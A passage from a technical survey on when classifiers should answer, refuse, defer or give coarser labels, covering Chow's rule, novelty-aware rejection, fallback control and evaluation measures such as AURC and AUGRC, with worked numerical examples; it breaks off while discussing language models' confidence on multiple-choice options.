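The simplest decision based on a classifier's confidence is whether to answer or refuse, and Chow's rule makes it by comparing expected penalties. Suppose a wrong label has a penalty of 1, a right one has none and a refusal has a penalty of c. If the label is right with probability p, the expected penalty for answering is 1 − p, so the system should answer when 1 − p is below c and refuse when it is above. With c = 0.2, it answers when p is above 80%. Kang and colleagues' reward scheme has the same threshold, because a refusal scores one point less than a right answer, and a wrong answer scores five points less than a right one.

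A system can follow this rule without exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that if p is above 80%, it makes no difference whether it is 88% or 96%. Calibration errors matter only when they move p across the threshold, in which case the rule is no longer the best one. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), a separate threshold for each class then gives a better trade-off between errors and refusals. For example, a classifier that is overconfident only about dogs needs a higher threshold for "dog" than for "cat".

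Often nobody can assign a numerical penalty to a refusal. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compare Chow's formulation, which needs this penalty, with two that don't. Developers can set the highest acceptable error rate among the answers and have the system answer as many inputs as possible, or they can set the share of inputs it must answer and minimise its errors. The best strategy has the same form in all three cases, which is to choose the label with the lowest expected loss and refuse if that loss exceeds a threshold.

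Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of 600 easy photographs, 10% of 300 harder ones and 40% of the remaining 100, and the developers accept an error rate of 4%. The system can answer the first 900 with 6 + 30 = 36 errors, which is 4%. It can answer photographs with a 10% chance of error because the easy ones bring the average down. It only needs to rank the photographs correctly by their chance of error. With two labels, temperature scaling never changes the ranking, but it can change which photographs pass a fixed confidence threshold of 80%.

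### Combining doubt about the label with novelty

Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish ambiguity rejection, for inputs whose label is uncertain, from novelty rejection, for inputs unlike the training data. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive one rule that covers both. They add up three costs:

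- the share of familiar inputs that the system answers wrongly, with weight 1 − c_in − c_out
- the share of familiar inputs that it refuses, with weight c_in
- the share of outliers that it answers, with weight c_out.

Refusing an outlier costs nothing. For an input x, let p_in(x) be its density among familiar inputs, p_out(x) its density among outliers, and p the probability of its most likely label if it is familiar. Refusing it adds c_in · p_in(x) to the total. Answering it adds (1 − c_in − c_out) · p_in(x) · (1 − p) for the chance of a wrong label and c_out · p_out(x) for the chance that it is an outlier. Dividing both sides by p_in(x) gives the best rule, which is to refuse when

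(1 − c_in − c_out)(1 − p) + c_out · p_out(x)/p_in(x) > c_in.

If c_out is 0, the density ratio drops out of the rule and the system refuses when 1 − p exceeds c_in/(1 − c_in), which is Chow's rule. If c_in and c_out sum to 1, the label probability drops out and the system refuses when the density ratio exceeds the same threshold, which is pure novelty detection. That threshold is 0.25 when c_in = 0.2. The table shows three inputs for c_in = 0.2 and c_out = 0.3, which leaves a weight of 0.5 for wrong labels.

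| Label probability | Density ratio | Left side of the rule | Decision (threshold 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.025 + 0.03 = 0.055 | Answer |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.025 + 0.3 = 0.325 | Refuse |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.25 + 0.03 = 0.28 | Refuse |

The rule amounts to a confidence threshold that rises with novelty. With these costs, the system must be more than 60% confident to answer when the density ratio is 0, 66% when it is 0.1 and 90% when it is 0.5. Above a ratio of two thirds, it refuses even if it would be certain of the label were the input familiar.

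Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, derived a rule of the same form for a system that must accept a minimum share of familiar inputs. Both groups show that if the system has exact values for the two terms, adding them is better than multiplying them, as the earlier method SIRC does.

The exact terms in this rule are never known, so Narasimhan and colleagues replaced them with existing scores and tested the resulting rule on a CIFAR-100 network. They measured a weighted error rate, averaged over many rates of refusal. With house numbers as outliers, the error was 0.318 for softmax confidence alone, 0.270 for SIRC and 0.204 for the new rule using SIRC's novelty score. With textures as outliers, the same version of the rule had an error of 0.461, worse than the 0.350 for confidence alone, while a version using another novelty score had an error of 0.241. The benefit therefore depends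 on how well the novelty score approximates the density ratio.

Franc and colleagues prove that no method can learn the best rule from familiar data alone without assumptions about the distributions. The same familiar data are compatible with many kinds of outlier, and the best refusals for one kind can be wrong for another. Their own method also uses a sample of unlabelled inputs from the setting where the classifier works, which developers can record.

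### When a class is missing from training

Narasimhan and colleagues also prove that refusing based on softmax confidence alone can be arbitrarily bad. They consider a classifier whose training data lack one class that appears in use, and set c_in + c_out = 1 so that only novelty counts. The best system then refuses an input when the probability of the missing class exceeds a threshold. Softmax confidence doesn't measure this probability, because the softmax divides all the probability among the known labels.

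Suppose a classifier knows the labels cat, dog and rabbit but not fox, and the three known animals are equally likely for every photograph. Softmax confidence is then 33%, whether the probability of a fox is 1% or 97%. With a confidence threshold of 30%, the system labels every photograph, which is always the wrong decision if nearly all the photographs show foxes. With a threshold of 50%, it refuses every photograph, which is always wrong if foxes hardly ever appear. For any threshold, there is some probability of a fox at which the system makes the wrong decision every time. The printed proof swaps accepting and refusing, but its conclusion holds.

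The setting with hardly any foxes is less alarming than it sounds. A system that answers there is right only a third of the time, so refusing would be sensible if wrong labels were penalized. Refusal counts as a mistake in the proof only because wrong labels carry no penalty.

High confidence can even be a reason to refuse. Consider a classifier that has no "fox" label and whose softmax confidence is the probability of each label, assuming that one of its labels is correct. If a photograph has a 38% chance of showing a cat, the confidence in "cat" is 38% when a fox is impossible and 95% when the chance of a fox is 60%.

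### When unfamiliar inputs have a valid label

The joint rule adds c_out for every outlier the system answers, whether or not the answer is right. This makes sense for a pizza, since any answer is wrong, but for a dog of an unseen breed it penalises a correct "dog" as much as a wrong "cat".

The second input in the table has a label probability of 0.95 and a density ratio of 1, so if outliers are as common as familiar inputs, it has a 50% chance of being an outlier. If the outliers are pizzas, the label is right with probability 0.5 × 0.95, or 47.5%, and refusing is sensible. If they are unseen breeds on which the classifier is right 90% of the time, the probability is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90, or 92.5%. Under Chow's rule with a refusal cost of 0.2, the classifier should then answer. In both cases, it should compare the refusal cost with its probability of error under the conditions in which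 it is working.

In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh (2025) compare an input's density among inputs the classifier labels correctly with its density among those it labels wrongly, without separating familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, ranking inputs by the ratio of these densities accepts the fewest wrong answers for any given share of right answers refused. This ratio ranks inputs in the same order as the probability that the classifier is right. Softmax confidence is therefore the best score if it equals that probability for every input, which is a stricter condition than being calibrated on average.

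Heng and Soh estimate the ratio by adapting the usual distance scores. They measure how far an input's features are from the training examples the classifier labelled correctly and from those it got wrong, and take the difference. They also combine this difference with the gap between the two largest logits. The table shows how well several scores ranked right answers above wrong ones, where 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is no better than chance. The image tests cover ImageNet and shifted versions of it, such as sketches, and the text test uses Amazon reviews that differ from the training reviews.

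| Score | CLIP, images | EVA, images | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Energy | 1.15 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| k-th nearest training example | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| Gap between the two largest logits | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Mahalanobis distance, right versus wrong examples | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| The last two combined | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

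The ordinary novelty scores were worse than softmax confidence throughout, and for CLIP the energy score was worse than chance. Comparing correctly and incorrectly classified examples made the distance scores far more useful, but on reviews the new scores were barely better than softmax confidence. The method learns what errors look like from the training data, so it should work best when the classifier fails on shifted inputs for reasons similar to those that cause its errors on the training data.

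Whatever score they use, developers need a threshold, which they usually choose using familiar data. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) recommends using a large validation set and a cautious statistical bound on the error rate. For example, if a classifier makes 2 errors in 100 accepted validation images, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. Such bounds don't account for changes in the inputs, so the paper also suggests weighting the validation data or adapting the network to the new setting.

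### When an answer is compulsory

Some systems, such as a program that sorts patients into queues, must always choose a label. If all mistakes are equally bad, a label's expected loss is one minus its probability, so the best choice is the most probable label, whether its probability is 51% or 99%. Temperature scaling and mixing with uniform probabilities don't change which label is most probable, so they don't change the decision in this case.

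They can make a difference when some mistakes are worse than others. The general rule, which Franc and colleagues also use in their 2021 analysis, is to weight the loss from each outcome by its probability and choose the action with the lowest total. Suppose a missed disease has a loss of 10, a false alarm has a loss of 1, and the probability of disease is q. Leaving the patient untreated then has an expected loss of 10q, and treatment has an expected loss of 1 − q. Treatment has the lower expected loss when q is above 1/11, or about 9%.

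A network estimates a 3% chance of disease from an unusual scan. A developer who follows the worst-case advice mixes this estimate with a uniform distribution weighted at 40%. The result is 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.218, about a 22% chance of disease. "Healthy" is still the more probable label, but treatment now has the lower expected loss. The table also includes referral to a specialist, with an assumed loss of 0.5.

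| Action | Expected cost at 3% | Expected cost at 22% |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.30 | 2.18 |
| Treatment | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Referral | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The patient, who would otherwise go untreated, is sent to a specialist if referral is available and treated if it isn't. A weight of only 13% on the uniform distribution is enough to cause the change from no treatment to treatment, and so is a temperature slightly above 1.5, which is within the range that ordinary calibration produces.

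Whether the change is an improvement depends on how common the disease is among patients with such scans. If 22 in 100 have it, treating all of them costs 78 and treating none costs 220. If only 3 in 100 have it, treating all of them costs 97 and treating none costs 30. With two labels, using uniform probabilities to express ignorance amounts to assuming that half of the patients with unfamiliar scans are ill. If the developers have reason to believe that the figure is 5%, the mixture gives 3.8% and the patient stays untreated. When costs are unequal, lowering confidence can therefore cause many unnecessary treatments, so it is not always the cautious choice.

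### Giving a coarser label

A system can also give a less specific answer. *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2024) describes a brain scan for which a classifier gives each of three malignant tumour types a probability of 33%. The system would refuse under an ordinary confidence threshold, but the three probabilities add up to 99%, so it can report a malignant tumour, which is enough for doctors to act quickly.

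The method of Goren and colleagues needs a tree of classes, such as beagle, dog, mammal, animal. After temperature scaling, the system starts at the most probable specific class. If its probability is below the threshold, the system moves up to the parent, whose probability is the sum over all the classes beneath it, and repeats this until the threshold is met. At the top of the tree the probability is always 100%, but the answer carries no information. Coarse answers earn partial credit. With 1,000 classes, naming a group of 10 earns two thirds of the credit for naming the exact class, because it narrows the possibilities from 10³ to 10.

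Across 1,115 ImageNet networks, a combined measure of errors and lost detail was about 15% better than with plain refusal. To aim for a chosen accuracy, the method finds the lowest threshold at which each labelled calibration image would get a correct answer, then sorts these thresholds. For a 95% target with 999 calibration images, it uses the 950th lowest. In tests on familiar images, average accuracy was within 0.02 points of a 95% target. The guarantee assumes that later images come from the same distribution as the calibration images.

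For an unseen breed, moving up the tree helps only if the classifier spreads its probability over several dog breeds. If it is 95% confident in "beagle", it will still answer "beagle". *ProHOC* (2025) addresses this by training a classifier at each level of the tree and allowing "none of these" as an outcome under every parent. If a photograph has a 95% probability of showing a dog and, given that it does, an 80% probability of showing an unknown breed, then "dog of an unknown breed" gets 0.95 × 0.8, or 76%. *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* (2026) likewise assigns inputs from new classes to the most fitting group in the tree. A classifier whose only labels are breeds has no correct label for an unseen breed until "dog" is added.

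### Deferral and fallback control

In many systems, refusing means deferring to a person, so the expected loss from refusing depends on how accurate that person is. Suppose a wrong diagnosis has a loss of 1, using a specialist's time adds 0.05, and the specialist is wrong on 10% of scans. Deferring then has an expected loss of 0.15, so a classifier with a 25% chance of error should defer. If the specialist is wrong on 30% of the unusual scans, deferring those has an expected loss of 0.35, and the same classifier should answer. A person's average accuracy can therefore be a poor guide if the classifier defers mainly unusual cases.

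Reviewers also have limited time, so Narasimhan and colleagues cap the share of inputs that the system may refuse. If a clinic can review only 50 of 1,000 scans a day, the system should send the 50 with the highest value on the left side of the joint rule. A fixed threshold could send hundreds on the day a new scanner arrives. Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers of safety-critical systems decide before deployment how to respond to alarms, both immediately and to correct the underlying problem.

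A moving robot has no neutral way to refuse, because it has to do something at every moment. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) simulated an aircraft that taxied using a network trained on images from clear mornings. When rain began after 20 seconds, the network's position estimates worsened immediately, and the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 runs. They object that many designs assume a safe fallback, such as handing control to a human. A delivery drone that lands as soon as its vision fails might come down on a busy road.

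Their controller plans ahead for vision failures. The developers first identify states in which the robot can stay safe without the vision network, such as standing on the ground away from the road. At each step, the controller computes a normal plan and a fallback plan that reaches one of these states using only reliable sensors, such as those for speed and orientation. Both plans must begin with the same action, so the fallback is still possible if vision fails a moment later.

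In a simulated flight across a road, the drone slowed down until it had a fallback plan for landing on the far side, and only then crossed. A comparison controller, which looked for a fallback only after vision had failed, had to land on the road.

The alarm that starts the fallback uses a novelty score, but Sinha and colleagues calibrate it to detect errors in the position estimate that are too large for the controller to handle. Unfamiliar weather therefore need not trigger a landing if the estimates stay accurate. To set the alarm, they record the novelty score at the first serious error in each trial run. They need at least 20 recorded failures to limit the chance of missing a failure to 5%, and the guarantee weakens if later failures differ from the recorded ones.

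## Evaluating confidence when the set of labels is fixed

Suppose a cat-or-dog classifier is right on 95 of 100 familiar photographs and on 85 of 100 photographs of unseen breeds. A perfect novelty detector flags all the photographs of unseen breeds and none of the familiar ones, which gives it an AUROC of 1. If the system rejects everything the detector flags, it throws away 85 correct answers and avoids 15 errors, but still makes 5 errors on the familiar photographs.

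The same detector is poor at finding errors. It flags 15 of the 20 errors (75% recall), but only 15 of the 100 photographs it flags are errors (15% precision). Its AUROC for telling right labels from wrong ones is 0.64. If the unfamiliar photographs all show pizzas, the detector flags 100 of 105 errors with 100% precision, and its AUROC for errors is 0.98. The AUROC for novelty is 1 in both cases, so it isn't enough on its own to determine whether rejecting the unfamiliar inputs is a good idea.

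### What a perfect novelty detector misses

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022, presented at AAAI 2023) that a safety monitor should detect inputs that are "out of model scope", whether or not they resemble the training data. A network's scope is the set of inputs it labels correctly. Retraining the network changes its scope, while the list of "out-of-distribution" test images stays the same.

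The experiments testing this idea used three sets of small images as familiar data: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of house numbers. Each was paired with nine unfamiliar test sets: three with new classes, three with brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of the familiar test images, and three with adversarial versions of those images. With two network designs, this gave 54 scenarios.

The researchers knew where every picture came from, so they could simulate a perfect novelty detector and measure its recall, the share of a network's errors that it caught. In the 18 new-class scenarios, the median recall was below 0.93, so the detector typically missed more than 7% of the errors, all of them wrong labels on familiar pictures. Recall was even lower for the distorted and adversarial pictures. Precision, the share of flagged pictures that the network had mislabelled, was always 1 for new classes,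 where no label can be right. It was considerably lower for the other shifts because the networks labelled many altered pictures correctly.

Recall on new classes depends heavily on the ratio of familiar to new-class inputs in the test. If a network mislabels a share e of familiar inputs and the test has r familiar inputs for every new-class input, a perfect detector's recall is 1/(1 + re). If e is 5%, recall is 95% when r = 1 and 67% when r = 10. Familiar inputs usually far outnumber new-class ones in real use, so a balanced test makes novelty detection look safer than it is.

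Guérin and colleagues also doubt that anyone can say when an input becomes unfamiliar. When they brightened the CIFAR-10 test pictures in steps, a 34-layer network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. No step clearly marks where the pictures become unfamiliar, but anyone with the correct labels can count the errors at each step.

The choice of target also changed the comparison between real detectors. Guérin and colleagues compared six, including Mahalanobis distance, the energy score and Outside-the-Box, which flags any input whose features fall outside boxes drawn around the training features. Outside-the-Box had clearly the highest recall for errors but not for unfamiliar inputs. The absolute results are optimistic because, for most of the detectors, the researchers used the threshold that worked best on each test, which a developer could not know in advance. Fitting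 Outside-the-Box without the training inputs that the network misclassified raised its average recall for errors from 0.75 to 0.77 and left precision at about 0.68.

### One score for the classifier and its confidence

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, found three faults in how researchers test confidence scores. Several research communities want to catch a classifier's errors, but each uses its own measures and baselines, so their methods are rarely compared. Most tests also cover few kinds of shift, since novelty detection researchers use only new classes and most of the others use only familiar data. Finally, researchers who present novelty detection as a way to catch a classifier's errors instead measure how well a score recognises data from another source.

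Measuring only how well a confidence score ranks correct labels above wrong ones is also not enough, because some methods change how the classifier trains. If a method makes the classifier less accurate, the extra errors may be easy to spot, which raises the AUROC for detecting errors even though the system is worse.

Jaeger and colleagues recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Coverage is the share of inputs the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. AURC is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so it reflects both the classifier's accuracy and how well its confidence scores rank correct answers above wrong ones. A lower AURC is better.

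Suppose a classifier labels five photographs and, in order of falling confidence, is right, right, wrong, right and wrong. If the system answers for the one, two, three, four or five photographs with the highest confidence, the risk is 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 or 2/5 respectively. These risks average 0.197. If the two wrong labels had the lowest confidence, the average would be 0.13, the lowest possible with three right labels out of five.

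The researchers tested a range of scores on six image datasets, with convolutional networks and with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The shifts included 15 kinds of corruption, unseen subtypes such as new breeds, tissue slides from other hospitals, and new classes. The table shows AURC for the transformer, multiplied by 1,000, so 105 means an average error rate of 10.5% among the answers. BREEDS is a set of ImageNet pictures sorted into 13 broad categories.

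| Test images | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BREEDS, familiar | 1.9 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| BREEDS, unseen subtypes | 105 | 120 | 159 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 69 | 79 | 83 |
| Tissue slides, other hospitals | 63 | 61 | 95 |
| CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 pictures as new classes | 238 | 226 | 219 |
| Wildlife photographs, new classes | 267 | 271 | 360 |

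Plain softmax confidence, sometimes averaged over 50 runs with dropout, was best or close to best on familiar images and on every shift except new classes. Results on new classes were mixed. Mahalanobis distance did best when a CIFAR-100 classifier was given CIFAR-10 images, but did much worse than softmax confidence on the wildlife photographs.

Earlier studies may have underrated softmax confidence because of a rounding error. Computers usually store these probabilities with 32 bits, so values very close to 1 round to exactly 1 and can no longer be ranked. With the transformer on CIFAR-10, this happened to 82% of the images. When Jaeger and colleagues used 64 bits instead, the AUROC for detecting errors rose from 0.86 to 0.95.

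### A correction to the risk-coverage measure

AURC gives too much weight to very confident errors, a flaw that Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) describe in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. Risk is the number of errors divided by the number of answers, so one very confident error makes the risk high at every low level of coverage. With 20 predictions ranked from most to least confident, an error in first place adds 0.180 to AURC and an error in tenth place adds 0.038.

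They propose dividing the number of errors among the answers by the number of all inputs, including the rejected ones. The average of this quantity over all levels of coverage is the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve, or AUGRC. If a is the accuracy and AUROC is the one for errors, then

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2.

This is half the probability that, for two inputs chosen at random, either both labels are wrong or only one is wrong and it has the higher confidence. The next table compares two hypothetical classifiers that each label 20 photographs.

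| Classifier | Places of its errors in the confidence ranking | Accuracy | AUROC for errors | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 20 | 90% | 0.50 | 0.182 | 0.050 |
| B | 9, 10 and 11 | 85% | 0.47 | 0.116 | 0.079 |

Classifier B is less accurate and ranks its errors worse, yet its AURC is much better. Its AUGRC is worse, as it should be.

The cat and dog classifier's overall accuracy is 90%, so random confidence scores would give an AUGRC of 0.05 and a perfect ranking of errors would give 0.005. The perfect novelty detector gets 0.0375, which is closer to the result for random scores.

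The flaw affects results on real data. Traub and colleagues compared 13 scores on six datasets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the three best scores on five of them. On CIFAR-10, one method had higher accuracy and a better ranking than another but a worse AURC, largely because of a few confident errors out of 446. The images involved were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC can also exaggerate the effect of labelling mistakes.

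Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used both measures in their benchmark, first posted in 2025, and softmax confidence kept its advantage at finding ordinary errors after the correction. Energy and maximum logit did well with a convolutional network on new classes near the familiar ones, while scores that compare features with class prototypes or neighbours did better on distant ones. Averaging over dropout runs helped when there were many classes but not when there were few. It raised the best AUGRC (again multiplied by 1,000) from 3.9 to 4.5 on familiar CIFAR-10 images, but lowered it from 97.1 to 91.4 on a set with 200 classes.

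AURC and AUGRC depend only on the order of the scores, so halving every confidence leaves both unchanged. Jaeger and colleagues consider calibration a separate task that needs its own measure. This is reasonable for a system that only needs to reject its least reliable answers, but a user who acts on the stated probability needs calibration too. Improving calibration can make the order of the scores worse. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, found that many popular calibration and novelty detection methods made right and wrong labels harder to tell apart by their confidence. Calibration methods often just lowered average confidence to match accuracy, and novelty detection methods made classifiers underconfident in correct labels.

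### How the choice of labels changes the test

Whether an input has a valid label depends on how finely the developers divided the classes. If a cat-or-dog classifier has never seen a foxhound, a photograph of one is unfamiliar but still has a valid label, "dog". For a classifier that must choose among twenty other breeds, the same photograph belongs to a new class. Suppose the breed classifier gives "beagle" 60%, "basset" 35% and the remaining breeds 5%. Every breed label is wrong, but if the developers add up the probabilities, they get 100% for "dog", which is right. The system should therefore reject the photograph if it has to output a breed and answer if it only has to output the species, even though the photograph, the network and the novelty score are the same in both cases.

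Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) note in *ImageNet-OOD* that a network that has only learned to tell dogs from vehicles may in effect tell animals from vehicles, so a cat could count either as a new class or as an unusual animal. To keep such cases out of their test set, they used WordNet, the tree of concepts from which ImageNet takes its classes. They widened each ImageNet class to the broadest category that still separated it from the others, and removed candidates that fell inside these categories. They also removed all living things, because WordNet groups them inconsistently. The remaining classes are clearly new, but they include no unseen breeds or species, so the test can't show how a classifier handles those.

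When every input comes from a new class, the expected calibration error (ECE) equals the classifier's average confidence. No available label is right, so every group of predictions has zero accuracy, and the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group is the group's average confidence. A classifier with K labels gets the lowest possible ECE, 1/K, by giving every label the same probability for every input.

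Even when a test mixes new-class inputs with familiar ones, expected calibration error (ECE) can be lower for a classifier whose confidence is the same on both. Suppose a classifier has ten labels, and a test contains 100 familiar photographs, of which it labels 95 correctly, and 100 from new classes, which it always labels incorrectly. If it reports 95% confidence on the familiar photographs and 10% on the others, the minimum possible with ten labels, its ECE is 0.05. If it reports 47.5% on all 200, its ECE is zero, because it is right on 95 of the 200.

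### Known classes among the outliers

Test sets meant to contain only new classes often include images of known ones. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, examined 400 random images from each of the common out-of-distribution test sets for ImageNet classifiers and counted those that showed an object from one of the thousand ImageNet classes, leaving out unclear cases.

| Test set | Images that show a known class |
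|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the overlap comes from the class names, as with Places' "hayfield" and ImageNet's "hay". Other images happen to contain a known object, such as a plane in a picture of the sky or a zebra among the striped textures.

Better networks are penalised more when an out-of-distribution test image also contains an object from a known class. One test photograph shows a flying fox with oranges, an ImageNet class, in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with enough confidence that its prediction counted as a false positive. A weaker network wrongly labelled the picture "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which counted as a successful detection.

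Even a perfect detector scores badly when many of the test images show known classes. If it accepts 95% of images that show known classes, it accepts about 57% of the Places images, all of which count as false positives. When Bitterwolf and colleagues examined a strong detector on Species, more than 85% of its "false positives" contained a known object. Removing such images from several test sets lowered the false positive rates substantially, and more for Mahalanobis distance than for softmax confidence, so the contamination had also hidden differences between the two methods.

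NINCO, built to replace older test sets, has 5,879 images in 64 new classes, and its creators checked each image themselves. Many scores did not consistently beat softmax confidence on it. Yang and colleagues' ImageNet-OOD is larger, with 31,807 images in 637 classes. It comes from the same collection as ImageNet, so its images differ less in style from ImageNet's. The older sets are still used. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes NINCO as reliable but also calls ImageNet-O a valuable benchmark, although a fifth of the ImageNet-O images in the 2023 count showed known classes.

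The advantage of newer scores shrinks on cleaner data. Yang and colleagues tested nine scores on 13 ImageNet networks. On OpenImage-O, the best score had an AUROC 5.5 points above softmax confidence, but on ImageNet-OOD no score beat it by as much as one point. They also tested whether the scores ranked sketches of known objects as more familiar than photographs of new ones. The AUROC was 0.46 for softmax confidence, 0.40 for energy and 0.26 for the distance to the nearest training examples. All three are worse than guessing, so a system using these scores will tend to reject a sketch of a known object before a photograph of an unknown one.

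In one comparison of softmax confidence with the maximum logit, the better score depended on the task. For telling ImageNet-OOD images from ImageNet images, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.805 and softmax confidence 0.798. For telling right labels from wrong ones, with every ImageNet-OOD image counted as wrong, softmax confidence had the higher AUROC, 0.869 against 0.841. The two scores ranked the new-class images almost identically, but the maximum logit ranked misclassified ImageNet images higher. That makes it better at detecting novelty, because those images belong to known classes, but worse at detecting errors.

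### Shifts that justify rejection

These points favour judging a detector by the classifier's errors. But some shifts that leave the correct label unchanged make the classifier perform much worse, and it may then be right to reject the affected inputs. Anthony and colleagues argue this for photographs of skin lesions with ink marks.

The main experiment tested how well 40 detectors separated clean photographs from marked ones, using 18-layer networks trained on 25,266 unmarked photographs with 25 random seeds. Most detectors did better when the mark was similar in colour to the lesions. For example, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink. Across ink and colour charts, when the colours were unlike those of the lesions, AUROC fell by an average of 7.1 points for detectors that use the features and 1.5 points for those that use the network's output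 or last features.

They call this the Invisible Gorilla Effect, after a psychology experiment in which people counting the passes of basketball players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit. To check that colour was the cause, they digitally recoloured the colour charts and found the same pattern for most detectors. In a second test, on chest X-rays, the networks had to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear bright. Mahalanobis distance was better at detecting bright squares added to the images than dark ones. When the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new networks, it became better at detecting dark squares.

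The likely reason is that colour varies widely among the training features, and Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to high-variance directions, so an unusual colour can add little to the distance. Removing the directions most sensitive to colour reduced the gap for several detectors.

The networks' accuracy fell by 20 points on photographs with purple ink and by 9 points on those with black ink, two of the colours that detectors tended to miss. The drop for purple ink is a convincing reason to reject those photographs. Suppose the network is right on 90% of clean photographs, a wrong label has a loss of 1 and a referral to a doctor has a loss of 0.2. With purple ink, the network would be right on 70% of photographs, so answering would have an average loss of 0.3, which is worse than referral. With black ink, it would be right on 81%, and answering would have an average loss of 0.19,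 slightly better than referral. Whether to reject therefore depends on the error rate, not just the presence of ink. The novelty score is a poor substitute for that rate. In this experiment, the correlation between the drop in accuracy for each colour and the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance was only 0.39.

### Reporting three kinds of input separately

A single novelty score can't show which kind of shift an input comes from. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested CIFAR-10 detectors on altered CIFAR-10 pictures, butterflies and handwritten digits. The detectors separated most of these from ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, but the scores of the different kinds overlapped heavily, and a classifier that tried to name the kind from the score did much worse. They also prove that, under broad conditions, quite different distributions of inputs can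 produce the same distribution of scores. The kind of shift matters because developers may want to clean up a noisy picture, discard an irrelevant one or retrain the network on a new class. Jaziri and colleagues' method recovers some information about the kind of shift by taking several measurements while a diffusion model removes noise from the picture.

In a test, unlike in deployment, researchers know which kind of input each example is. They can report results for the three kinds separately, using the same temperature and rejection threshold for all three, both fitted without the test data.

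| Kind of input | Figures to report | Figures that mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Accuracy, NLL, ECE, AUGRC, and errors and refusals at the threshold | AUROC for errors without the accuracy |
| Unfamiliar with a valid label | The same, for each type and strength of shift | AUROC for novelty |
| New-class | Share of inputs answered at the threshold, and average confidence | ECE as a measure of calibration |

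The last row omits NLL because computing it requires a correct label. Li and Hoiem's E99, the error rate among the most confident predictions, is also useful for the first two kinds of input. A report should include the full list of labels, since the list determines which inputs belong in the second row and which in the third. Someone should also check the new-class images by eye.

Separate figures also let readers calculate the result for their own mix of inputs. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong label and 0.2 for a refusal. One system refuses whatever a perfect novelty detector flags. The other refuses when its confidence is low. It refuses 10 of 100 familiar photographs (including 3 of the 5 it would mislabel), 30 of 100 unseen breeds (including 10 of the 15 it would mislabel) and 60 of 100 pizzas.

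| System | Cost per 100 familiar photographs | Cost per 100 unseen breeds | Cost per 100 pizzas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 5 | 15 | 100 |
| Refuses unfamiliar inputs | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Refuses when confidence is low | 4 | 11 | 52 |

Suppose a test set has 800 familiar photographs and 200 unfamiliar ones, of which 150 show unseen breeds and 50 show pizzas. Refusing unfamiliar inputs gives a total penalty of 80, and refusing low-confidence inputs gives 74.5. With 50 photographs of unseen breeds and 150 of pizzas, the penalties are 80 and 115.5. Refusing at low confidence is better as long as pizzas make up less than about a third of the unfamiliar photographs. A benchmark that pools all the inputs fixes this share in advance, which determines which method scores better.

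## Language models that must answer

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can choose each token from its whole vocabulary, so unlike a cat-or-dog classifier, it can write "I don't know" or "none of these". It is limited to a fixed set of labels when someone restricts its answers. For example, developers train language models to sort text into a closed list of topics, multiple-choice tests allow only the letters A to D, and a prompt can forbid "I don't know". A test that gives no credit for "I don't know" has much the same effect.

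### Confidence over the answer options

To measure a model's confidence on a multiple-choice question, researchers often divide the probability it gives each option letter by the total for all the option letters. Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia and offers only Sydney, Melbourne, Perth and Brisbane. Without the options, the model would give Canberra 95%, Sydney 3%, Melbourne 1%, and Perth and Brisbane 0.5% each. The four options total only 5%, so the division raises Sydney from 3% to 60%. The same effect occurred when a classifier with no "fox" label was given the photograph of a possible fox.

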